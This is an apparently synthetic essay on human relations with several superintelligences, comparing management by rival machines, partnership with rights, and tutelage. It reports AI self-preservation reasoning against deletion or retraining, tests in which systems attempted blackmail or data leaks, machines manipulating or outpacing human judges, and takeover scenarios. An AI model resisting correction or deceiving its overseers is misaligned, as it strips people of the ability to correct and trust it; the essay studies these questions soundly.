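# Living with several superintelligences: models of human-machine relations in a world without a single dominant power

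## What it means to live with several superintelligences

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Several could arrive at about the same time, in different countries or companies, and perhaps none would ever dominate, though much of the writing on the subject imagines a single system, or its owner, taking control of the world. People living among several superintelligences would need to know who decides when humans and machines disagree, what each side provides to the other, if anything, and who enforces the terms against parties much cleverer than any human judge.

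Nobody has lived with several superintelligences, so the evidence comes from formal models, history, biology, and the behavior of current AI systems. Its quality is uneven. A fair amount of the disagreement also arises because writers use terms loosely and have different situations in mind.

### Superintelligence, alignment, hegemon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a mind far better than the ablest humans "in every significant cognitive domain". He counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as intelligence, along with book learning, so a machine that beat every mathematician but could not understand a negotiating partner would not qualify. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks no mind could meet this definition. In The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, he argues that every real mind has to trade some abilities against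 others, and that nothing can be best at everything. His argument seems weaker than it sounds, since a machine could be far from perfect in every field and still be better than people in all of them.

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book compares humans in a future with superintelligence to gorillas today, whose fate depends more on people than on gorillas.

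Alignment is harder to define. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a narrow technical sense, in which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes a broader definition from Richard Ngo and colleagues, in which an aligned system pursues goals that match human values or interests. The two definitions are nearly equivalent when there is one machine and a united humanity, but they differ when there are several machines with several owners. A system that faithfully helps one government blockade another is aligned in the first sense, but the people short of food would hardly agree that it matches human interests. Alignment here means the degree to which an AI system's goals include what humans want, and in a divided world one has to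 specify which humans.

A hegemon is one actor, human or machine, strong enough to impose its will on all others. A multipolar world has several actors of comparable power, none of which can dominate the rest. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The term is wider than hegemon. It covers a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, but also a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself.

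Suppose five superintelligences signed a pact and built machinery strong enough to punish any of them that broke it. There would be no hegemon, yet the pact might well count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Some of the more hopeful pictures of a multipolar world probably describe singletons of this kind.

Later writers take the contrast between singleton and multipolar scenarios from Bostrom's 2014 book. Katja Grace's reading-group guide to it, *Superintelligence 17*, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world, whether this happens on its own or because people arrange it for safety. Forecasting such a world requires knowing each agent's goals and how the agents would interact. In his economic example, Bostrom assumes cheap machine substitutes for human labour, a rapid introduction, little regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to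 about the price of the machines, possibly below what a person needs to survive, while the owners of capital collect all of the income, which would be large.

The conclusion there depends heavily on the assumption about property rights, which means that somebody already protects human shareholders from any machine that might try to take their shares. In a multipolar world, it is unclear who would provide that protection.

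### Machines with owners and machines with goals of their own

The word "multipolar" covers two cases. In the first, rival states or companies own the machines, and each machine obeys its owner. In the second, the machines pursue their own goals, whatever their makers intended. Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell came close to this distinction in a 2014 statement quoted in *Planet in Peril*, by the historian Michael Bess (2022). In the short term, they wrote, AI's impact depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Bess adds that people became good at controlling objects and animals but have always struggled to control other people, because people deceive, surprise and outsmart each other. Machines with their own goals would be hard to control for the same reasons.

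When superintelligences have owners, living with them is partly a problem between groups of humans. If an American machine and a Chinese machine each carry out their owners' orders, the two countries still have to avoid fighting each other, and ordinary citizens still have to keep some hold over the powerful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, approach much of the subject this way, using the standard tools of international relations. They expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests and not humanity's. They also point out that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, so two sides could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that the operators of an obedient machine gain power in proportion to its abilities, and that probably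 no human deserves that much trust.

Two problems would remain even if every AI system obeyed the humans it served. *What are some claims or opinions about multi-multi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 work on humans who delegate tasks to AI systems, and separates the problems of having many humans from those of having many machines. Many humans will have conflicting wishes, and social choice theory studies how to combine them. Game theory covers how the machines will act on each other, which matters because even perfectly loyal machines could draw their owners into a war that none of the owners wanted.

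In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write about independent machines throughout. In their multipolar outcome, several superintelligences shape the future by cooperating or fighting, and humans are a minor party. They ask us to suppose that each new machine has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If one machine defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will take humanity's side, and humans might also join coalitions with some of the rest, as small states do. They allow that humans could instead become civilian casualties of a long war among the machines. The arithmetic works only if each machine's values don't depend on the others', which seems doubtful for copies of one model or for systems with similar training. Still, the example is far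 from the owned case, because nobody gives the machines orders and the humans' position depends on who will support them.

Machines could also move from one of the two cases to the other, or fall between them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that today's AI agents already promote goals of their own through decisions that no human fully controls, and that the law therefore cannot rely on holding their principals accountable. Its evidence includes simulations designed to create conflicts between AIs' goals, in which leading systems sometimes attempted blackmail or tried to leak users' data. Because the tests were so contrived, they are good evidence that obedience can fail but give little indication of how often it would.

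A superintelligence might also switch to new backers. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who imagines one sending its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promising to help them dominate the world. Those governments would host the machine, and might even legally own it, but it would still have its own agenda. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that human institutions must ensure that no faction would gain from unleashing a machine against another.

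Independence is different from misalignment. A machine might care about people even if it answers to nobody, and a perfectly obedient machine might serve an owner who doesn't care about them.

### Three tests for any proposed relationship

A proposal for living with several superintelligences needs to specify who makes the final decisions, what each side can withhold, and what makes each side keep to the terms.

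Whoever prevails when humans and machines disagree and neither gives way has the last word. This is often not the party that makes the daily decisions. A central bank may set interest rates without asking the voters, but the legislature keeps the last word if it can rewrite the bank's mandate. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what happens to this kind of delegation when the agent is far more capable than the people who appointed it. For a power of override to be real, he argues, it must rest with identifiable human institutions, and using it must not require abilities that those institutions lack. A committee that has the legal right to switch a machine off but cannot tell when to do so would seem to fail this condition.

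The machine's kindness does not change the answer either. Rost takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit the idea that a ruler dominates people if it could interfere with them at will and they cannot effectively contest this, even if it never interferes. If humans own the machine, "humans" is an incomplete answer to the first test, because the humans with the last word might be a dozen people in one capital.

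Humans have leverage over machines if they can withhold something from them or make them worse off. They might withhold labour, land, electricity, legal recognition or cooperation. Machines can also withhold things, including their work and knowledge. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyses how far human leverage might extend. It assumes that the machine is misaligned, greedy and stronger than people, then weakens the human position step by step. At first humans can flee, and the machine has a reason to hold back because unrestrained plunder would drive them away and cut its future income. Next they have nowhere to go, and the machine takes some but not all of what they make. In the last and bleakest version, the machine has no long-term stake in humanity's future, and humans protect themselves by threatening to produce only enough for their own subsistence, which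 would make robbery unprofitable. In every version, people are protected because they could stop producing something, so the argument doesn't apply if the machine has no use for what they produce.

The third test concerns enforcement. Aristotle observed that the Etruscans and the Carthaginians had agreements about imports and written articles of alliance, but no common magistrates to enforce them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes humans and AI as being in the same position, living in a world of statelessness. Agreements can still hold if each side gains too much to break them, fears how others would respond, or cares about keeping its word. A proposal should specify which of these it relies on, because they fail in different circumstances. For example, an arrangement based on mutual gain fails when one side stops benefiting, while one based on the machines' good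 character fails if people have misjudged that character.

The three answers also depend on each other. Rost applies six conditions to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited remit: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience under stress. Rost finds structural failures in four of the six, and better institutional design might repair two of them. More troubling, checks that work separately in existing institutions begin to fail together, because they all rely on the same human capacity for oversight. Rost considers only one authority, but several rival machines might conceivably supply some of the oversight that humans lack.

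*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) takes a different approach, drawing on ecology as well as AI research, but proposes three similar conditions for lasting coexistence: reversibility, reciprocity and governance. These correspond roughly to who has the last word, what each side can withhold, and enforcement.

Most proposals for a multipolar world follow one of three models. In management, humans keep final authority and use rival machines to check one another. In partnership, humans and machines deal with each other as separate parties, and both gain. In tutelage, machines hold final authority and use it for the good of the humans in their care. The table lists the answers each model depends on, which may or may not be correct.

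| Model | Who has the last word | What each side can withhold | What makes the terms hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Humans | Humans: electricity, computing power, permission to operate. Machines: honest work | Rival machines that expose one another's misconduct, and human power to shut them down |
| Partnership | Neither side alone | Humans: labour, resources, legal recognition. Machines: goods, services, knowledge | Gains to both sides, and rules that both accept |
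| Tutelage | Machines | Humans: little beyond their cooperation. Machines: protection and provision | The guardians' own values, and the watch they keep on one another |

Management works best with machines that have owners, though a manager would want it to keep working when machines sometimes disobey. Partnership and tutelage both assume that machines can act in their own right, since property cannot make a bargain or hold an office.

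### Earlier classifications

The physicist Max Tegmark earlier set out twelve scenarios in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and Conn (2017) summarises them briefly in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In three of them, nobody builds a superintelligence. Five more feature a single machine, as dictator, gatekeeper, hidden god, captive or zookeeper. Only the "libertarian utopia" clearly has people living beside several superintelligences, and it relies on property rights to keep the peace, as Bostrom's wage forecast relied on them to hold. The list helps readers imagine a wider range of futures, but it is less useful for comparing arrangements within a multipolar world because it includes only one. Kelly's five images in The Technium (pets, aliens, spirits, slaves, overlord) capture what dealing with a machine might feel like, but the same party has the final say whether the machine is a pet or a slave.

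Misaki Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop on machine ethics, applies Aristotle's classification of regimes to three scenarios. Aristotle's *Politics* sorts regimes by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or their own. A singleton is rule by one, and becomes a philosopher king if alignment succeeds and a tyrant if it fails. A multipolar world, in which a few states or companies hold the technology, is rule by the few. Inoue expects it to be an oligarchy, and thinks an aristocracy that governs for everyone's benefit is possible but highly improbable. The third scenario, which comes from Japanese alignment researchers, beginning with a 2017 interview with Hiroshi Yamakawa, is an "ecosystem" in which many AI systems, people and companies depend on one another. This is rule by the many, and becomes either a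 well-ordered polity or mob rule. Inoue judges it the most promising of the three.

The second axis, "For whose benefit?", immediately distinguishes a kind guardian from a cruel one. The three tests are about power, so they would give the same answers for both until the question of enforcement came up.

Inoue assigns outcomes to scenarios mostly by definition. The multipolar world is defined as one of perpetual competition among contenders with no fundamental interest in anyone else, so Inoue unsurprisingly classifies it as an oligarchy. The ecosystem is defined as interdependent, and Inoue infers from this that it "inevitably" includes the common good. The account of the singleton is contradictory. Under its definition, others' welfare would not count even if alignment succeeded, but Inoue then claims that successful alignment could produce a philosopher king. Inoue also confuses owned machines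 with independent ones, describing the multipolar rulers as states and corporations in one sentence and as the competing machines themselves in the next.

Even the first axis, the number of powers, is less reliable than it looks. Aristotle argued that the number of rulers is incidental, and that the real difference between oligarchy and democracy is wealth and poverty. Whether people still own something the machines need might likewise matter more than whether there are three superintelligences or three hundred.

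Inoue gives one argument for the ecosystem that goes beyond definition. Advanced systems with almost any goal would try to preserve a network they depend on, because its collapse would threaten the goal. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but Inoue earlier uses the same premise to predict that advanced systems will try to control humans, because humans make their plans less certain. The argument also covers only members whose loss would hurt the others. Machines that depended on one another for chips, power and repairs, and did not need people, would have this reason to preserve their network but not to keep humans in it.

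## Management: humans set rival machines to check one another

In the management model, humans make sure that several machines of similar strength exist, arrange for each to gain by exposing the others, and decide between them when they disagree. The model relies on the idea that machines with no need of people might still inform on one another if they gained by it. No human has to match a superintelligence, just as voters who could never run a finance ministry can still dismiss a government after the opposition has examined its accounts.

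This model is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to build a perfect machine, since rival machines would look for each other's flaws. It also guards against misuse by owners, because no company or government would have the only machine that could rule everyone else.

### Brin's reciprocal accountability

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin proposes having rival AIs check one another. In his reading of history, the only way anyone has ever restrained powerful people is by giving other powerful people a reason to catch them out. Lawyers compete this way in courts and companies in markets, under rules that limit cheating. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. He would extend it to machines because he expects that humans will soon be too slow to notice when an AI lies, while another AI could keep up.

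The machines would first have to become individuals. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, complained that nearly everyone in the field pictures AI as a corporate slave, an ever-spreading blob or a single all-controlling Skynet. Because a court cannot try something without a distinct identity, Brin wants every machine above a certain level of ability to have a registered name and a "soul kernel", a core that stays in one known piece of hardware even if most of the machine's work happens elsewhere. Customers and rival machines could query the kernel to check the machine's identity, and refuse to deal with a machine that failed to answer. A less capable program would need a registered machine to vouch for it.

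A machine that exposed real misconduct would earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds electricity to the list and compares the machines to lawyers, whom people already hire to fight other lawyers. Brin sees an advantage over ordinary regulation because the watchers would grow cleverer along with the machines they watch, so the method might keep working long after human inspectors had fallen behind. He doesn't promise that it will, but he thinks no other method could keep working that long.

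The comparison with lawyers leaves out the court. Lawyers mostly follow the rules because a judge can jail them, a professional body can end their careers, and no law firm is stronger than the state. In Brin's scheme the nearest equivalent is the refusal to do business, which hurts a machine only while it has something to gain from the people and machines that refuse. Brin openly declines to design a court, on the grounds that he is in no position to dispense justice to gods. His reason is reasonable, but it leaves undesigned the part of the scheme that humans are supposed to run.

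### Naam's plural AI

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, is concerned more with how many machines there should be and who can use them than with how to discipline them. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts two ideas of a safe world. In the one he calls Singleton, the most trustworthy people build a single flawless system and happen to do so before anyone else. In the other, Plural, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from the checks that many users and systems place on one another. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, as with every earlier technology. He still prefers it because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He says the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants a singleton.

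In his later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), Naam sees no natural monopoly at the frontier because customers can switch language models almost effortlessly, which was never true of operating systems. He considers several competing laboratories with private models much less risky than one, and thinks openly published models reduce the risk further. He adds that defenders of websites and infrastructure need the tools that attackers have. He would also like the whole AI community to use each other's AIs to check each other's AIs, as Brin proposes, but without Brin's soul kernels and prizes.

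Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up on family stories of a government that routinely lied. The century of such governments he cites is good evidence about people and a strong reason not to give one company or state the only superintelligence, but we can conclude little from it about machines with goals of their own. No one has yet had a superintelligence, so the lack of runaway cases doesn't show whether the danger is large or small.

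Naam seems to accept such a limit. Asked what would change his mind, he said he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. A superintelligence is an obvious candidate. His argument therefore looks strongest for much weaker AI, or for a world in which other machines could stop the dangerous one. In a comment on the July essay, Rod Deyo raised a related worry that variety isn't automatically good, since a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons wouldn't make the world safer. This objection is serious if the machines mostly help attackers.

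### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people can influence whether technology helps attackers or defenders. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that terrain that is easy to defend helps people stay free. Switzerland can manage with a weak central government and constant referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The stateless hill peoples of Zomia, in highland Southeast Asia, kept their freedom in similar terrain, while the open Eurasian steppe produced no comparable societies. Buterin wants engineers to develop technology that protects people as mountains do, a programme he calls "d/acc", for defensive acceleration (the d also stands for decentralization and democracy). It favours vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and local supplies of essentials over technology that mainly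 helps attackers.

Buterin (2025) applied the idea to superintelligence in *My response to AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a dominant AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they were. If the strongest machine can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, ultraviolet lamps and air filters in buildings.

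He roughly estimates that better air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these give a factor of 18, near the top of his stated range of 10 to 20, and he concludes that even measles would stop spreading. That conclusion holds only near the top of the range. In a population without immunity, one measles case infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 brings that to one or fewer, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease still spreads. The multiplication also assumes that the three measures don't overlap. And a superintelligence could presumably design something worse than measles.

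Buterin says a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. The defences can work only if the leading machine doesn't control every local security force, can't hack all the others at once, and hasn't persuaded the public that defence is pointless. He thinks these conditions fail where one actor gets very far ahead. If every machine grows at the same exponential rate, a small proportional lead stays small. If growth speeds up as a machine becomes more capable, the lead widens and the second-strongest machine soon offers little protection.

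Buterin himself has been pessimistic about whether a balance among superintelligences would last. *My techno-optimism* describes how Ethereum's community deliberately reduced the share of its most popular client software from above 70% to below 45%, because the market was not going to do it. He wrote that once machines were stronger than people, no force could push them back into balance, and that even a stable balance might leave humans as pets. He preferred to merge humans with AI, starting with brain-computer interfaces. Humans managing rival machines would also have to maintain the balance deliberately, but with far less power over the parties than Ethereum's community had.

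The alternative is to let one careful company win. In late 2026 Scott Alexander defended a fallback called Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous, work on safety, and release their system only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, judged the plan by a rule from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly by that rule. If several laboratories adopted it, each would regard the others' decisions as dangerous and an arms race would follow, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Buterin would instead combine public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight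 across borders.

Alexander answered that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He and Buterin agree more than their essays suggest. They disagree mostly about what to do when bargaining fails, where Buterin has the stronger case if defences can be made to work, and otherwise Alexander does.

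### From accusation to verdict

Suppose machine A writes the control software for a city's water supply and hides a backdoor in it. Machine B, from another company, finds the backdoor. For management to work, several steps must then succeed in sequence.

The city has to be able to tie the software to A, and to punish A rather than a new copy of it. This is harder than registering a car. Brin cites the identity consultant Guy Huntington, who discusses a medical AI that changes its functions within seconds but must still leave a trail that others can inspect. Huntington also considers programs that make many copies of themselves, all serving one larger entity like workers in a hive. Brin expects clever machines to forge any identity that consists only of a code, so he wants one tied to hardware.

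Next, B must prefer exposing A to leaving it alone. It might if it stands to win the water contract, but it might not if A and B are near-copies with the same goals. Brin's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* therefore asks for a diversity of types, designs and minds competing on fair terms. (Whether rivals would prefer to combine against people is a separate and larger question.) Then B needs a reward for reporting A, such as a share of A's computing power. Finally, a human has to understand B's report and decide whether it is true and whether what A did was wrong.

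Human judging is the first step to fail. Hardware can keep a machine's identity fixed however clever it becomes, and electricity remains a reward for as long as machines need more of it, but human understanding doesn't grow with the machines. *IIIc. Superalignment*, from Situational Awareness (2024), already used the backdoor example, noting that the human raters who help train AI models wouldn't know whether a piece of code contained one. By then, laboratories had gone from paying raters a few dollars to paying experts about $100 an hour.

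Researchers disagree about how long better methods can hold off the failure. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks better grading of AI output will help for the next few model generations, but he gives each current approach at most an even chance of letting humans control a superintelligence. At an August 2026 debate, written up by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, who studies how weaker judges can oversee stronger systems, signalled strong disagreement.

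A confused judge can encourage false accusations, because the reward depends on the verdict. Suppose B gains 10 units of computing power when the judge upholds its accusation and loses 10 when the judge rejects it. A good judge upholds 90% of true accusations and 10% of false ones, so a true accusation earns B 8 units on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) and a false one loses it 8. If the machines become too advanced for the judge to follow, and the judge upholds 60% of all accusations, true or false, then every accusation earns 2 units on average. B does as well by inventing crimes as by finding them, and inventing them is less work. No change to the reward or the penalty fixes this, because it would change the payoff of true and false accusations equally.

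Some accusations stay easy to check however clever the machines are. If machine A has a backdoor, machine B can hand over the exact input that opens it, and a clerk with an ordinary computer can test that input, even though finding the flaw might take a superintelligence. Much technical misconduct may be this easy to confirm, and management could last longest in those cases. But a clerk can't test the charge that A's advice on a trade treaty will leave the country helpless in twenty years. Such charges are a particular problem for Brin's scheme because it doesn't require anyone to define misconduct in advance, so the judge has to work out both what happened and whether it was bad.

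Buterin proposes giving a person who faces a superintelligent persuader a slightly less superintelligent analyser on their own side. He mentions an early and much simpler example, a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. An analyser could help a great deal, but the person has to trust it, and if they can't judge the persuader, they probably can't judge the analyser either. Using several analysers from different makers would reduce this problem but not remove it.

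Humans could also start approving whatever most of the machines agreed on. Management would then have turned into tutelage, because the machines would be making the final decisions, even if they still policed each other well, as Brin hopes.

### Tipping the balance

A weak side can sometimes decide a contest between strong ones. For example, a small party in parliament can bring down a coalition. People with little power of their own might likewise choose which machines prevail.

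Suppose the world contains 10 units of power and a coalition needs 6 to prevail. A member is decisive if the coalition would fail without it. The number of possible coalitions in which a party is decisive gives its Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power.

If three machines have 3 units each and humans have 1, humans never decide the outcome. Any two machines have 6 units between them, which is enough to prevail without the humans, while one machine and the humans have only 4.

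If the machines have 4, 3 and 2 units and humans still have 1, there are seven winning coalitions. Humans belong to four of them but are needed in only one, where they join the machines with 3 and 2 units against the machine with 4. A member's position is decisive if the coalition would lose without it. Of the 12 decisive positions, the machine with 4 units holds five, the other two machines hold three each, and humans hold one.

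| Machines | Humans | Decisive positions in total | Held by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 12 | 1, alongside the 3 and the 2 |
| 5, 2, 2 | 1 | 10 | 1, alongside the 5 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1, plus a veto | 10 | 4 |

Brin asks for machines of roughly equal strength, but the equal case is the one in which humans have no influence. The third row, where one machine has 5 units, is more worrying because humans can be decisive only by joining the strongest machine and making it win.

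These results are fragile. If a coalition needed 7 units instead of 6, humans facing three equal machines would hold 3 of the 12 decisive positions, as many as each machine. Nobody would know the real threshold, and, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI the way one counts missiles. The example also treats every coalition as equally likely. In the second row, the machine with 3 could join the machine with 4 and win without humans, so humans would have to offer it something better.

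One unit in ten probably also overstates the human share. Humans with *h* units are decisive only if some group of machines holds at least 6 − *h* units but fewer than 6. With 1 unit, humans need a group that holds between 5 and 6, and with a tenth of a unit, they need one that holds between 5.9 and 6. Human support would then matter only if the machines were almost perfectly balanced at the right moment.

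Humans would be far better off with a veto than with a small voting weight. If they could block any outcome, they would be decisive in all four of the remaining winning coalitions, even against three equal machines. Bitcoinist quotes a similar idea from Buterin for a global "soft pause". The most powerful AI chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies, and in an emergency the world could cut its computing capacity by 90–99% for a year or two. The veto would last only while machines couldn't make or seize chips outside the scheme, and it would need inspectors whom rival states trusted.

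### How weaker peoples fared between empires

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy lived between French Canada and the English colonies, in what is now New York State. In the summer of 1701, its leaders promised the French in Montreal that they would stay neutral in future wars with England. That same summer in Albany, they gave the English Crown their claims to western hunting grounds in return for protection. For about half a century, both empires courted the Confederacy with gifts and trade because each feared it would join the other.

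The policy ended when one of the rivals lost. In 1759 Haudenosaunee warriors joined the British siege of Fort Niagara, and French Canada surrendered the next year. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back the gifts because Britain no longer had to compete with France for Haudenosaunee support. During the American Revolution the Confederacy split between the two sides, and in 1779 American troops burned about forty of its towns. In the 1783 peace treaty, Britain gave up its claim to the region and did not mention its Indigenous allies.

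Siam, now Thailand, did better between British Burma and French Indochina, though it still lost a lot of territory. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. The Siamese had hoped for British help, but Britain advised them to settle, and they gave up the Lao lands east of the Mekong. Three years later Britain and France agreed, without including Siam, to leave the centre of the country alone as a buffer between them. Siam had lost more provinces to both powers by 1909 but never became a colony.

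The difference seems to lie mainly in what the rivals wanted. Britain and France both stayed in the region, and each preferred an independent Siam to having the other next door. Skill mattered less than one might think, since the Haudenosaunee were excellent diplomats and still lost once France had gone. People living among superintelligences would need at least two of them to last, and would need to hold something that each wanted to keep from the other. They would also be negotiating with parties more intelligent than themselves, whereas Haudenosaunee and Siamese negotiators were as clever as the Europeans they dealt with.

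### Humans in the crossfire

A manager of rival machines wants them hostile enough to inform on each other but not so hostile that they fight, and that balance may be hard to strike. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that a long war among machines could kill humans as bystanders, and the burned Haudenosaunee towns show what can happen to a small party in somebody else's war. Even people far from the fighting could die. *My techno-optimism* notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, not from the blasts and initial radiation, and a war among machines could break them too.

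Brin would confine the rivalry to arenas such as courts and markets, where the loser forfeits money or standing and no one uses violence. Human societies manage this fairly well, though they rely on a state that is stronger than any of the competitors. Buterin's defences don't need a stronger authority. An air filter works whether its owner is the target or downwind of it, and a town that can make its own food and power is more likely to survive a war it has no part in. Deterrence protects bystanders less well, because it works on an attacker who takes the victim into account, and two machines at war might not take people into account at all.

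Defenders of plural AI can also reply that a single ruler is no safer. Having only one superintelligence would spare people from being caught in conflicts between machines, but nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. Buterin says that building up one dominant AI removes the countermeasures people would need in that case. This is a good reply to anyone who proposes a singleton, but it does little to answer people who would prefer not to build superintelligence yet. Buterin agrees with them that slowing down would be safer.

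The machines might also manipulate the humans. Buterin asks his readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. He thinks that, given enough time to talk, they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. Under management, the child has several slaves, and each can warn the child about the others' tricks. Brin likewise expects that machines with the same skills would detect and denounce a mass manipulator. Having several slaves is clearly safer than having one, but a machine can manipulate its human judge even with true reports, by choosing which of its rivals' crimes to mention and when. All the slaves would also gain from a paper that freed them all.

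Human overseers would be safer if no single body could authorize much alone. Under the soft pause, chips stop working unless several bodies renew their approval each week, so a machine trying to manipulate them would have to persuade all of them, repeatedly, while its rivals tried to expose it. A machine able to persuade one committee might well persuade five, but it would have to do so in front of competitors that would lose computing power if it succeeded. This is probably as much protection as rivalry can give overseers who no longer understand what they are judging.

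## Partnership: trade, legal rights and mutual dependence

Humans have less to judge when they are partners with machines than when they manage them. A hospital that buys a vaccine from a machine needs to know whether the vaccine works, which a trial can establish, but it doesn't have to follow the machine's reasoning or judge its character. A partnership might last because both sides gain from trade while living separately under a common law, or because they come to depend on each other so much that neither could cope alone.

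### Why each side would strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case for trade. It begins with the fact that an AI system is legally its owner's property. The owner may copy, retrain or delete it at will, and the police and courts would help if the system resisted. If a system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner will want to replace it. A capable system can foresee this, and it can't pursue any goal after deletion, so it has a reason to resist. Because the state would side with the owner, a system that resists one company has to prepare to fight everybody. The whole population would therefore face the danger of retaliation for a replacement that profits the company.

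Salib and Goldstein model relations between humans and AIs as a two-player game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack means trying to disable the other side permanently, since a half-finished attack would invite revenge. The payoffs are in invented units, so only their relative sizes matter.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
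| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and humans face the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

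The conclusion depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers have an advantage over defenders, so that attacking a peaceful opponent yields a higher payoff than leaving it alone, and they acknowledge that other games might fit the situation. If defences of the kind Buterin wants reduced the payoff of a surprise attack from 5,000 to 2,000, neither side would gain by attacking an opponent it expected to stay peaceful.

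Punishing AIs that misbehave would not help in this game, because a machine that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose by misbehaving. The law could instead forbid owners to delete or rewrite a system needlessly, much as cruelty laws protect animals, while still letting them make it work full-time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AIs then get 1,500 by obeying and humans get 3,500. Both prefer this outcome, since the AIs would get only 1,000 by rebelling and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone.

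But the arrangement works only if there are more than 4,000 units to share, because the AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no protection of this kind could keep the peace. Anything the AIs gain from the arrangement also comes at humans' expense, so the AIs would have good reason to expect humans to take it back.

### From one fight to many trades

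Humans and AIs could sign small contracts with each other. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Without enforceable contracts, each party does best by taking what the other offers and handing over nothing, so neither trades. If a court penalizes cheating, both parties keep their word, and each gains 3 units in the game-theoretic model. A peace treaty could not prevent war in the same way, because the losing side would have no court left to sue in.

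A successful attack earns 5,000 units but ends the game, whereas trades earn each side three units and can continue, reaching 5,001 units each after 1,667 trades. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property, and sue those who damage them. Property rights would stop owners from confiscating what an AI earns, and the right to sue would stop people from extracting bargains by threatening to destroy it. Corporations, which also aren't human, already have all three rights. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs freely copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, because each of these could upset the balance. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote.

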